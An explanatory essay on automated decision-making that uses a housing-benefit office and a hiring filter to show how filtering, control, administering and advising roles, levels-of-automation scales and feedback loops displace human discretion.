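# The roles computers play in automated decisions, and how much human discretion each displaces

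## What does it mean for a computer to decide?

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to settle questions that people would otherwise settle, or to help people settle them. It covers the spam filter in an email account, the cruise control in a car, the software that works out a tax bill and the credit score on a bank employee's screen. Lawyers, engineers, psychologists and scholars of public administration all study it, but they do not all mean the same thing by "decision". The systems vary widely in how much discretion they leave to people.

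An office that pays housing benefit could use a computer in at least four ways that might all be marketed as "automation" but affect caseworkers very differently. The computer could sort incoming claims and send only the doubtful ones to staff, which removes the rest from their view. It could run the building's heating, which doesn't affect how claims are decided. It could work out each award from the claimant's income and order the payment, which takes over the central part of the caseworker's job. Or it could suggest an award to a caseworker, who then sets the figure and is free, at least on paper, to ignore the suggestion.

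### Decisions and decision rules

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguishes two senses of making a decision, in response to the objection that a computer cannot decide anything because it only carries out instructions. In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, such as picking a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating and weighing the options first, which Arthur Samuel's early checkers program did when it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses only a thin sense, in which a decision is the output of a computational procedure. The thin sense is more useful for comparing systems, because it covers both a thermostat and a benefits program without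 requiring agreement on whether either of them thinks.

Moor also separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Plenty of people might be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the authority. The same distinction applies to software. Two housing offices could run identical award programs, but one might send the figure straight to the payment system while the other requires a caseworker to approve it first. An inspector could not detect this difference by reading only the code.

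A decision rule is a procedure that assigns an action to each case. The housing office's rule might be to start from 600 a month and subtract half of any income above 200. Every claimant with an income of 700 then receives 350. For the heating, the rule could be to run the boiler whenever the room is below 20 degrees. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, calls a rule mechanical when it is a well-defined, step-by-step process that a computer can carry out, and gives the thresholds for a tax credit as an example. Some mechanical rules come from statistics instead of legislation, and use how often similar past cases had a given outcome. The office's sorting program would probably use a rule of this kind, with old files showing which claims tend to contain errors.

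Such rules are older than computers. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, points out that Canada's Income War Tax Act of 1917 fixed the tax due by formula. The Act left the minister to decide what counted as a reasonable allowance for depreciation, which then went into the formula. So a rule can be entirely mechanical and still depend on someone's judgement about its inputs. And when an official complains that a computer has taken away a choice, a paper rule may have removed it years earlier.

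### Discretion over the case and over the rule

Discretion is the range of outcomes that a person is allowed to choose between, and can bring about in practice, in a given case. A caseworker has discretion if they can set an award anywhere from 300 to 400, but not if they can only confirm an award of 350.

Scholars of public administration usually mean something more by discretion. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of child welfare, takes its definition from Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucrats, the front-line officials who apply a policy to people. Discretion here is these officials' ability to use their own judgement, including value judgements, in complex and uncertain situations. McCann goes further and treats discretion as a duty to reason with an open mind about the particular person whose case they are deciding. An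 official can fulfil that duty even when only one outcome turns out to be reasonable.

An official who may grant or refuse a request, but signs whatever comes up on the screen, has a real range of outcomes available yet has not exercised discretion in McCann's sense. A definition based on outcomes misses that failure. However, it applies to a driver or a hospital doctor as readily as to a public official, and an observer can at least begin to check it, though it is hard to quantify.

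The definition requires both permission to choose and the practical ability to choose. Suppose the housing office lets caseworkers depart from the recommended award but expects each of them to handle thirty claims a day. That leaves sixteen minutes a claim in an eight-hour day. If a departure takes forty minutes of form-filling, caseworkers have permission to choose but, on most claims, no practical ability to do so. McCann worries that staff who cannot meet their workloads without algorithmic help may stop forming their own opinions.

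Software can have the same effect more directly. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* describes how the design of a mandatory system can suppress a line of reasoning that the law permits. A court that later reviews the decision has no basis for asking why the official did not reason that way. Software can also allow choices that the law forbids. A caseworker who can type any figure into the payment screen, but may lawfully enter only one, has no discretion either.

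Discretion over a case also differs from discretion over the rule. McCann gives the example of car insurance in British Columbia, where the front-line providers who sell basic cover cannot vary the tariff for any customer. The Insurance Corporation of British Columbia has a good deal of latitude in determining the formula behind the tariff, but it does so for all drivers at once, not for individual customers.

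Computer systems increase the number of people who shape the rule. According to McCann, people exercise discretion when they decide whether to use an algorithm at all, choose a particular one, design it, shape its input and interpret its output. Some of these people never meet a claimant. A programmer who decides whether a birthday cheque from an aunt counts as income is making benefits policy, perhaps without noticing. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers embedded incorrect rules in American public-benefits systems.

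Displaced discretion is choice that a person had before a computer system was introduced and no longer has, whether it disappeared or moved to someone else. Justine Knebelmann, Victor Pouliquen and Bassirou Sarr studied a deliberate case. According to Speck (2026), in *IFS Working Paper*, they used the first digital property tax census in Senegal's capital for an experiment on replacing officials' discretion with algorithmic assessment. By contrast, the clerk who issues dog licences in Vancouver has very little discretion to lose, since anyone who supplies the required information and pays gets a licence, and McCann sees no problem in automating that. Vancouver also has muzzle rules for dogs with a known propensity to attack without provocation. Deciding which dogs those are takes judgement, so a program that decided it would displace some discretion.

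McCann also argues that discretion never moves into the algorithm. A program's outputs may be unpredictable, or even random, but that variation is not judgement. This fits Moor's view better than it first appears to, because an office can give a computer the power to decide while the caseworker's discretion passes to a designer, a manager or a legislator, or disappears.

### Three speeds of feedback

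Feedback is information about the results of past actions that a person or machine uses to choose or correct later ones. A heating system on a timer, which runs from six in the morning until six at night whatever the weather, works in open loop, meaning it acts without measuring the result. A thermostat closes the loop by continually measuring the temperature and correcting for it. *Henry Yin on what the cyberneticists got wrong* (2022) lays out the standard engineering picture, in which a person specifies a set point, such as the desired speed on a cruise control, and the controller works from the difference between the set point and the current state. If the set point is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the boiler runs until the difference of 3 degrees falls to zero.

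Here the feedback arrives during the action, in time to correct it. But when the housing program awards a family 350, it gets no feedback on whether the family managed to pay its rent.

Any feedback tends to arrive between cases. A caseworker whose award is overturned on appeal in March will probably treat a similar claim differently in April. Samuel's checkers program learned similarly over many games, by changing the weight it gave to different features of the board. This slower feedback is less useful when a case is new. *Street level algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a content-moderation program that is likely to misclassify a new slur with high confidence. A correction can improve how the program handles later posts, but only after the first one has gone through.

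The rule itself changes slowest of all, as when a legislature changes the 600 to 650 or an engineer retrains a model on new data. Recht notes that statistical rules become outdated because the population changes faster than people update the rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason. Medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

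The line between learning from cases and revising the rule is blurry, since Samuel's program in effect rewrote part of its own rule as it played. A workable test is whether the change happens under the existing procedure or requires someone to alter that procedure. It helps to assess each speed separately, because a system can be good at one and very bad at another. The thermostat corrects the room's temperature all day, but nobody may have reconsidered the 20-degree setting since the building opened.

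### Four roles

These definitions give three questions to ask of any system: what it decides, what feedback it uses, and what choice a person loses. The answers for the computers in the housing office differ enough to justify four separate names.

*Filtering* is deciding which items or cases reach a person. A program that sorts claims does not set awards, but a caseworker cannot use judgement on a claim the program does not pass on. *Advice from the Oracle* (2018) argues more generally that people lose some control over their lives when a machine decides which information is relevant enough to show them.

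*Automatic control* is steering a physical or technical process towards a set target, usually by feedback and without a person acting each time. The computer decides each small correction, so a person no longer makes minute-by-minute adjustments but normally still sets the target. Automatic control assumes that the process behaves consistently enough for a design developed in the lab to work outside it. *Small World Models* (2026) calls this assumption the backbone of control engineering.

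*Administering* is applying an organisation's rules to individual cases to produce a binding outcome, such as a benefit or a penalty. The award program administers when its figure goes straight to payment. The caseworker then loses any say they had over the individual award, and feedback comes late, through complaints, appeals and amendments to the rules.

*Advising* is giving a score, forecast or recommendation to a person who has the authority to decide. MYCIN, a medical program that Moor discussed, asked physicians about a patient with a bacterial infection, recommended a therapy and could explain how it had derived the recommendation from its 200 or so rules. The physician could still prescribe something else, so formally a computer that advises takes no choice away. In practice, how much discretion people exercise depends a good deal on how often they override the computer, meaning that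 they depart from what it decided or recommended. It also depends on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output without enough scrutiny. Zuiderveen Borgesius regards many of the discrimination risks as similar for fully and partly automated decisions because of this tendency.

The four roles are working categories rather than an established scheme, and published classifications make different distinctions. *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2024) distinguishes expert systems, which simulate a specialist's reasoning, decision support systems, which help a person analyse data, and automated decision-making systems, which work without human intervention. A thermostat and a benefits calculator both seem to belong to the last class, although only the thermostat has a thermometer to correct it. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*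 (2024) divides the decision process among a moderator, which supervises the process and moves it forward, a generator, which builds feasible solutions, and a decider, which picks one. Each can be a human, a machine or a mixture. This scheme is better for analysing a single system, and it fits advising well because the machine generates and the person decides. Other authors use levels of automation, which range from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything.

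Real systems often combine roles. Upturn's *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* describes automated decisions as coming from a mix of human judgement, conventional software and statistical models. Even the housing office's sorting program also decides claims if those it doesn't send to staff go straight to payment. Some designers combine roles on purpose. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) presents software for procedures such as the allocation of school places in Spain. The software checks the conditions set by law and, where the law leaves discretion, advises the body in charge by setting out the legal options that remain, with justifications.

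A computer's role can also shift without any change to its program. McCann imagines an animal shelter where an algorithm reads adoption forms, recommends that an employee approve, reject or look further, and highlights parts of the form. The employee checks the highlighted parts, looks over the rest for anything that suggests a different answer, finds nothing and follows the recommendation. McCann concludes that this employee kept and exercised discretion, but that conclusion depends on the employee looking over the rest of the form. If staff at a busy shelter come to read only the highlighted parts, the algorithm is filtering the form as well as advising on it, even though nobody decided to give it that role.

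## What do levels of automation measure?

Computers in the same role can do different amounts of the work, which engineers and psychologists usually grade on a scale of levels of automation. The idea grew out of an earlier attempt to work out which jobs suit people and which suit machines.

In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, studying air traffic control for the US National Research Council, listed what people and machines each do better. The group credited people with noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a book by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, reprints part of the list for machines, which includes responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and then erasing it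 completely, and reasoning deductively.

A designer who uses Fitts's list divides a job into functions and assigns each one to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine. In the housing office, the computer would probably do the arithmetic and a caseworker would assess claims with doubtful accounts. Some entries are outdated, since few designers would now choose a person to store a large archive. Because each function goes entirely to one or the other, the method also doesn't cover a program that proposes an award for a caseworker to approve. Sheridan writes in his book that he and William Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not.

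### Ten levels, and what a person loses at each

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about remotely operated underwater vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. People have since applied its ten levels of automation to many other kinds of work. The table applies them to a housing award, using the version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

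| Level | What the computer does | What the caseworker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Work out and set the award alone |
| 2 | Lists every possible award | Pick any of them |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Pick from the short list |
| 4 | Suggests one award | Follow the suggestion or set another figure |
| 5 | Pays the suggested award if the caseworker approves | Approve or refuse |
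| 6 | Pays it unless the caseworker objects within a set time | Veto the payment before the deadline |
| 7 | Pays it, then always tells the caseworker | Learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Pays it, and tells the caseworker only if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Pays it, and tells the caseworker only if the program selects it for notice | Wait for a notice that may not come |
| 10 | Pays it and ignores the caseworker | Nothing |

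The caseworker's options start to narrow at level 3, when some awards are left off the short list, although the wording leaves open whether the caseworker may still pay an amount that is not on it. At level 5 the options are clearly restricted, because the caseworker can refuse to pay 350 but cannot pay 340 instead. At level 6 the caseworker loses the power to approve, because the payment goes ahead unless they object, and at level 7 they lose the veto. From level 8 the caseworker is no longer entitled to be told about the payment without asking, and from level 9 they may not be told even if they ask.

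By level 7, the caseworker has no discretion left over the case, and the levels above it differ mainly in what the caseworker finds out. A caseworker who hears about a wrong award can try to prevent the next one. But moving from level 8 to level 9 displaces no choice over the award, while moving from level 4 to level 5 displaces most of it. The numbers rank the levels but don't mark equal steps, so averaging or subtracting them would be a mistake. They also leave out how long a person has to act. Level 6 includes both a caseworker with two days to veto a payment and one with ten seconds.

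Some systems do not fit any single level on the ladder. At MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab in the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was building a mechanical arm that an operator could program to take a nut off a bolt. Once the operator had guided the arm through the steps and saved them, one button made it grip the nut, turn it by 180 degrees and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, meaning the nut was still on the bolt, the arm turned it again. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick. The operator chose both the task and the method, which suggests a level near the bottom, but the computer made each movement without needing approval, which suggests level 6 or higher.

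### One system, four grades

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this problem by giving a separate level to each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Brooks's arm then has a low level for choosing an action and a high one for carrying it out. The stages are fairly independent. Hospital software could diagnose a patient without human help and leave the treatment to a physician, or it could automatically choose a treatment based on a physician's diagnosis.

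A system at the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles can be graded on all four stages. The legal philosopher John Danaher describes it in a 2015 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, drawing on a book by Luke Dormehl. To detect fraud, a program searches the registry's stored photographs for faces that look too similar. When it finds a pair, it automatically issues a letter revoking both drivers' licences.

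The grade for gathering is high because the program goes through the photographs unaided, but it is probably not the maximum because the program relies on a collection that the registry built for its own purposes. The analysis is fully automatic. The choice is too, since a match leads straight to revocation and no official approves or vetoes it. The action, issuing the letter, is also fully automatic.

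However, the exact level for choosing is hard to give. Levels 7 to 10 depend on whether the person is told about the decision. Here the driver learns of it by letter but never had the power to make it, while an official might hear nothing until the driver complains. Sheridan and Verplank had in mind one operator at a set of controls, whereas a public decision involves at least an official and the person whose case it is. A level could therefore be misleading if it doesn't specify whose choice it measures.

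### Beyond a single ladder

Cummings (2014) complained in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that engineers had made little progress in more than sixty years at balancing roles between people and computers. She had earlier helped develop the human-automation collaboration taxonomy, which subdivides the choosing stage among the moderator, generator and decider introduced above. Each role has one of five grades: human only, mostly human, evenly shared, mostly automated or fully automated, so there are 125 possible combinations.

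*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* illustrates the three parts with a delivery round. The moderator turns a complaint about the round into a question, such as how a driver can reach every client in a day. The generator builds and compares possible routes, and the decider picks one. A dispatcher who picks the route counts as a fully human decider, but may still have lost some discretion. Analysts who write route-planning software usually minimise distance or time, and much less often consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. If the software offers no route with a good lunch stop, the dispatcher cannot choose one.

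Danaher divides the process into sensing, processing, acting and learning. For each of these, people may do the task alone (1), share it with an algorithm (2), supervise an algorithm that does it (3) or leave it entirely to the algorithm (4). This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible procedures, which he writes as codes such as [1, 1, 1, 1] for a wholly human one. He borrowed the approach from Christian List, who had mapped the possible ways for a group to reach a decision and then used a few conditions to rule most of them out. Danaher offers no such conditions and calls his coding relatively crude.

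He does say that he would worry much more about [1, 3, 1, 3] than about [3, 1, 3, 1]. In the first, an algorithm takes over the thinking (analysis and learning), while in the second it only collects data and implements actions, which he calls drudge work. But his own example of a tax agency makes this doubtful, because "acting" there includes concluding whether someone owes more tax or deserves a penalty. An algorithm that reaches that conclusion is not doing drudge work, even with a supervisor. The 2000 model avoids this confusion by making choice a separate stage.

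Learning is still a useful addition because it covers feedback between cases, which the earlier scales leave out. Leyer, Dootson and colleagues, in *Decision-making with artificial intelligence*, include it in a simpler scheme for consumer services. Either a person or an AI system can do each of three steps: assess the options, make the decision and assess the results. This gives seven patterns, excluding the wholly human one. In a music streaming service, for example, the software assesses and picks the songs, and the listener gives feedback by discarding some of them. The listener no longer chooses the next song but has some influence over later ones.

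Steven Alter, who studied computer systems for managers in the 1970s, looked instead at how directly a system's output determines the decision. His order starts with "file drawer" systems, which retrieve a record, followed by systems for analysing data, models that estimate the consequences of a proposed decision, and optimisation models. It ends with "suggestion models", which calculate a specific answer to a fairly structured problem. In the housing office, the first type would look up a claimant's income, a model in the middle would estimate how a higher award would affect the budget, and a suggestion model would produce a figure of 350. The caseworker could have the same formal authority in each case, but has much less left to work out when the screen already shows 350. Alter's order therefore distinguishes between advisory systems that Sheridan and Verplank's scale would mostly place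 at level 4 or below.

### Automation, autonomy and delegation

People often use "automated" and "autonomous" to mean the same thing. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, separate how much of a task a machine takes over from how independently the machine works. Their five levels of automation are familiar: the machine offers options, acts with approval, acts unless a person vetoes, acts and then informs, or acts without informing anyone. Technical autonomy has five levels of its own, which depend on the answers to four questions:

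- Can a user or observer trace how the system gets from input to output?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Can the system learn from experience?
- Can it expand its original input, for example by drawing on other systems?

A simple calculator is at the lowest level of autonomy, because anyone can trace how it works and it never changes. A system is at level 2 if it always gives the same answer for the same inputs but weights them in ways the user cannot follow, and at level 3 if its output also varies, perhaps because of a deliberate random element. Machine learning raises a system to level 4, and a connection to new data from the internet raises it to level 5.

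The housing office's award program combines high automation with the lowest autonomy. A learning system that only advises caseworkers would have low automation but high autonomy. The housing program displaces far more of the caseworker's discretion, even though it is simpler. Autonomy matters more for discretion over the rule, because whoever wrote the housing formula can foresee every award, while a program that keeps learning may produce awards that nobody would have chosen in advance.

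The autonomy ladder is rather rigid because it classes every system that learns as hard to trace. A simple model that updates itself, and whose formula is published each time, has no obvious place on it. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that their yes-or-no questions simplify matters and that each characteristic can be present to different degrees.

Automation also differs from delegation, which is how much of a decision a person hands over to someone or something else. *A Classification of Decision Automation and Delegation in Digital Investment Management Systems* (Rühr, Streich and colleagues) graded 30 "robo-advisers", online services that manage people's investments. For each step, it recorded whether the firm's staff, an algorithm or both did the work, and how involved the customer was. Customers had no say in the initial selection of funds at any of the services, even though human staff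 made that selection at 80% of them. An algorithm drew up the investment proposal at every service, but about a third gave the customer some say in it.

So the least automated step was the one that left customers with no choice. A level of automation measures how the work is done, which can be a poor guide to who has lost discretion. Shneiderman (2020) similarly treats human control as a separate dimension from automation and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. A thermostat that lets the householder change the target temperature achieves this in a small way.

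### The driving levels

The best-known applied scale is J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. SAE published the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not need a driver to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver reasonably could.

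These levels depend on who steers, who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. They do not measure who chooses the destination, because the standard leaves that choice out of the driving task. A passenger in a Level 5 car might be free to go anywhere, or might have no choice if an employer's dispatch program sets the destination.

Level 0 does not guarantee that the driver always decides, because a Level 0 car can still brake against its driver's wishes. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition of the standard excluded automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in how the car moves. The 2021 edition also excludes them, on the grounds that they act only for a moment, which makes sense for a standard about sustained driving.

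### What happens when the automation fails

Researchers also hoped that levels would predict how well people and machines perform together. Bainbridge (1983) had noted the irony that designers of industrial automation try to replace the human operator but leave that operator responsible for abnormal conditions. If a higher level gives people less practice and less reason to pay attention, they may do worse when they suddenly have to take over.

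Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by automation and by results and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means results rose with every increase in automation, −1 means they fell every time, and 0 means there was no overall trend.

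More automation generally went with better performance when the automation worked (an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across 11), as did the workload they reported (−0.24 across 12), although individual experiments disagreed a good deal on both. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

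They also suspected that the main danger arises when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. They attributed this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions for themselves. If so, taking away someone's choice would also make them less able to use it when they get it back. But only two of those six experiments measured recovery after a complete breakdown, and both came from members of the same team, so the −0.90 figure is weak evidence.

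Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Routine performance improved with automation in one of these, got worse in another and showed no trend in the other two. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery, and it found no effect. Four experiments could hardly have revealed whether expertise affects the trade-off, though Onnasch and her colleagues had reported that it made no difference.

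Jamieson and Skraaning added an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not significantly affect routine performance or workload, but the operators' awareness of the situation improved, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would worsen. Their first table of these results had no entry for recovery by hand.

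Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then presented a simulator study with expert operators as a test of the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that features of the simulation and its measures limited what anyone could conclude from the study. They have a point, because failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. But their reply does not provide the missing evidence that professionals recover worse at higher levels.

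*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partially automated driving as also mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, and others did not. It seems reasonable to expect some trade-off for a novice with a simple task, but for an experienced operator in a complex plant, the level of automation alone currently predicts very little.

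### Can work be split between person and machine?

Some critics think that better experiments would not help, because the approach treats work as a set of pieces to divide between people and machines. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this case in their 2002 article *MABA-MABA or abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA, a nickname for Fitts's list, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that a machine that takes over a task also changes the work that remains and creates new work, such as setting the machine up and figuring out what it is doing.

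In the housing office, too, a caseworker who moves from setting awards to approving them has a new task, which is to judge when the program is likely to be wrong. Levels 4 and 5 describe what the caseworker may do with the program's suggestion, but not the extra skill or time that checking it would take.

Practitioners have had related difficulties with the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report on flight-deck systems, which found that several airlines had begun with policies that ranked automation in strict levels. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, so the features had no single order. In oil drilling, a technical group had considered the levels over five or six meetings. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone present found them useful, nobody said yes.

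David Kaber, a human factors engineer whose defence of levels prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's paper, admitted that the predictions were unreliable. But he considered levels useful and the best thing researchers could offer designers, and did not want to discard them without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could answer some of the doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative does not justify keeping a theory that predicts poorly. The dispute matters somewhat less because, as Sheridan's book explains, the original report was never meant to guide design.

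Levels of automation are easier to defend as a vocabulary than as a theory. A designer, a union or a court can learn far more from "pays the award unless a caseworker objects within two days" than from "automated", whether or not level 6 predicts anything about performance. People evidently still want such terms. Researchers have since proposed levels for AI agents, and scholars of public administration distinguish three forms of automation in public decisions. The terms don't have to be ranked, though. The airlines that gave up their rigid levels still named the individual features and let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

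## What is decided when a computer filters?

A filter narrows what a person can choose from, much as level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale does, but it usually removes whole cases instead of possible outcomes for one case. The housing office's sorting program can therefore determine the outcome of claims that no caseworker sees.

### Score, threshold and destination

Most filters start by giving each item a score, such as the probability that an email is spam or the number of keywords a résumé shares with a job advert. The program compares the score with a threshold and diverts the items on the wrong side of it.

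Some thresholds combine several tests. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied micro1, a recruitment platform where an AI system interviews applicants. For one junior software job, applicants earned a pass label if they had two years of relevant experience, scored at least 70% on an automated proctoring check, and received ratings of at least mid-level from the system on three technical skills and on soft skills. Other thresholds are relative. If an employer always passes the top 10%, whether an applicant passes depends on who else applied.

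Somebody has to choose the threshold, however accurate the score is, and whoever chooses it has discretion over the rule. An employer short of recruiters, for example, will probably set it high.

How much choice remains over a single case depends on where the filter sends the items it holds back.

| Destination | What a person can still find | What they can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, unless the program keeps a log | Nothing, unless the sender tries again |
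| Recoverable folder | Every item, until it expires | Each removal, by moving the item back |
| Ranked list | Every item, but the low ones take longer to reach | The order, by reading further down |
| Triage queue | Every item, but some get less attention or get it later | The priority, if the rules let staff change it |

Gmail's spam folder keeps messages for 30 days, and Gmail passes doubtful messages on to the user, possibly with a warning. In *Automating ethics*, Loukides (2019) contrasts this with a credit card company whose fraud detection repeatedly rejected his card at a restaurant he often visited. The company couldn't fix the transactions or prevent more rejections. Both filters ran automatically, but only Gmail let him override the decision. A spam folder preserves only the recipient's choice, though, because the sender can't move a message out of it and may not know it went there.

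A ranked list can act as a filter even though it keeps every name. A recruiter who has time for only the first 200 names on a list of 10,000 is in effect applying a threshold of 200, although nobody chose it.

### Ten thousand applications

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 come from suitable people. Its filter passes 80% of the suitable applications and 5% of the other 9,500. The recruiters therefore see 875 applications, 400 of them suitable and 475 unsuitable. If they recognise 90% of the suitable ones they see, they choose 360.

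Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so 72% of the suitable people get through both. The recruiters miss 40 suitable people, and might catch some of them with more time or training. But they cannot recover the 100 that the filter has already removed, so even perfect recruiters would choose only 400.

The employer could move the threshold. The second row below shows the original filter, and the other rows use invented but plausible pass rates.

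| Threshold | Suitable passed | Others passed | Total to read | Suitable removed | Suitable chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 (60%) | 95 (1%) | 395 | 200 | 270 |
| Original | 400 (80%) | 475 (5%) | 875 | 100 | 360 |
| Loose | 450 (90%) | 1,425 (15%) | 1,875 | 50 | 405 |
| Very loose | 490 (98%) | 3,800 (40%) | 4,290 | 10 | 441 |

As the threshold is loosened, recruiters have to read more applications for each additional suitable person. Going from the original threshold to the loose one adds 1,000 applications and 50 suitable people, or 20 applications for each. The next step adds 2,415 applications and only 40 suitable people, or about 60 for each. The table's figures also depend on recruiters staying equally alert however much they read. If their recognition rate fell from 90% to 80% at the loose threshold, they would choose 360 people, the same number as at the original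 threshold, despite the extra reading.

Whether the filter displaced much discretion depends on what the recruiters could do before. At two minutes each, 10,000 applications would take 333 hours to read. If the recruiters had time for only 875 and picked them at random, they would see about 44 suitable ones instead of the 400 they see with the filter. For the employer, the filter removes a mostly theoretical choice among all 10,000 applicants and improves the choice among those whose applications its recruiters have time to read. The 100 suitable people whom the filter removes are worse off, because a random draw would have given each of them about a 9% chance of having their application read by a person.

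Moving the threshold also can't fix a score that ranks people badly. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) tested this on 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs, comparing a single judgement by a language model with a two-agent procedure that reflects how candidates present and defend their qualifications to an employer. With the two-agent procedure, the share of applications that advanced rose from 33.3% to 39.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The procedure also rejected some applications that the single judgement had advanced. No threshold on the single judgement recovered the applications that the two agents consistently selected. So changing the screening procedure changes who reaches a recruiter, even if the employer keeps the same model and passes about the same number of people.

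### Errors that nobody sees

The employer can check its recruiters' choices by following up the people they hire. The filter is harder to check because usually nobody interviews the applicants it rejects, so nobody finds out whether they were suitable. The recruiters could see exactly the same 875 applications even if the pool had held 800 suitable people and the filter had passed only half of them, removing 400 suitable people instead of 100.

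Retraining the filter on its own results can make this worse, because a hiring filter that learns only from the people it passed gets no evidence that it was wrong about the others. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a similar loop in policing. When police pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime, they register more crime there, which then seems to justify sending more officers.

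Engineers can avoid the gap by training on past human decisions, which exist for every applicant. A British medical school did this in the 1980s with its old admission files, which recorded whom the staff had admitted but not who would have made a good doctor. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.

A more direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of the rejected cases. If the employer sent its recruiters one in ten of the 9,125 rejected applications, they would read about 912 more and recognise about nine suitable people. Allowing for the 10% they overlook, the employer could estimate that the filter had removed roughly 100 suitable people. But this would more than double the reading, and because suitable cases are rare, it would find only nine, which is not many to base an estimate on.

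*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) proposed a more selective approach, a résumé filter that scores applicants partly on their potential upside. It used data from professional services recruiting at a Fortune 500 firm. As MIT Sloan explains, the filter gives an "exploration bonus" to applicants about whom the firm knows least, perhaps because their education or work history is unusual. The firm stands to learn most from giving them a chance. This is probably a more efficient way to learn than a random sample, but it doesn't give a simple estimate of how many suitable people the filter rejects.

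### Corrections and clicks

Spam filters get better feedback because the people who see their errors can recognise them. A user can mark junk in the inbox as spam and a genuine message in the spam folder as "not spam". People presumably check their inbox far more often than their spam folder, so they probably correct missed junk more reliably than misfiled genuine messages. Loukides doesn't want every filter to learn this way. For example, he would not want estate agents to "correct" a program so that it recommended houses based on race or religion.

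News and video feeds also learn from their users, but without asking them for corrections. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) describes closed loops in which algorithms categorize people without their knowledge, measure how they respond and then reclassify them. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities", and each film a viewer picks can change how Netflix classifies them.

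A social media feed resembles a thermostat, except that the company sets the target instead of the user. Companies generally choose engagement, which keeps people scrolling past paid content. Clicking on an infuriating story therefore makes the feed more likely to show similar ones, whether or not the user wants them. A story the feed never shows gets no clicks, so the feed, like the hiring filter, gets no feedback on what it excludes.

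Farrell and Fourcade worry mainly that people can contest a category only if they know about it. Google News once showed Loukides articles about a conspiracy to deny Cornell students hamburgers. He guessed this was because he had studied at Cornell, but he couldn't be sure and had little control over what it showed him next.

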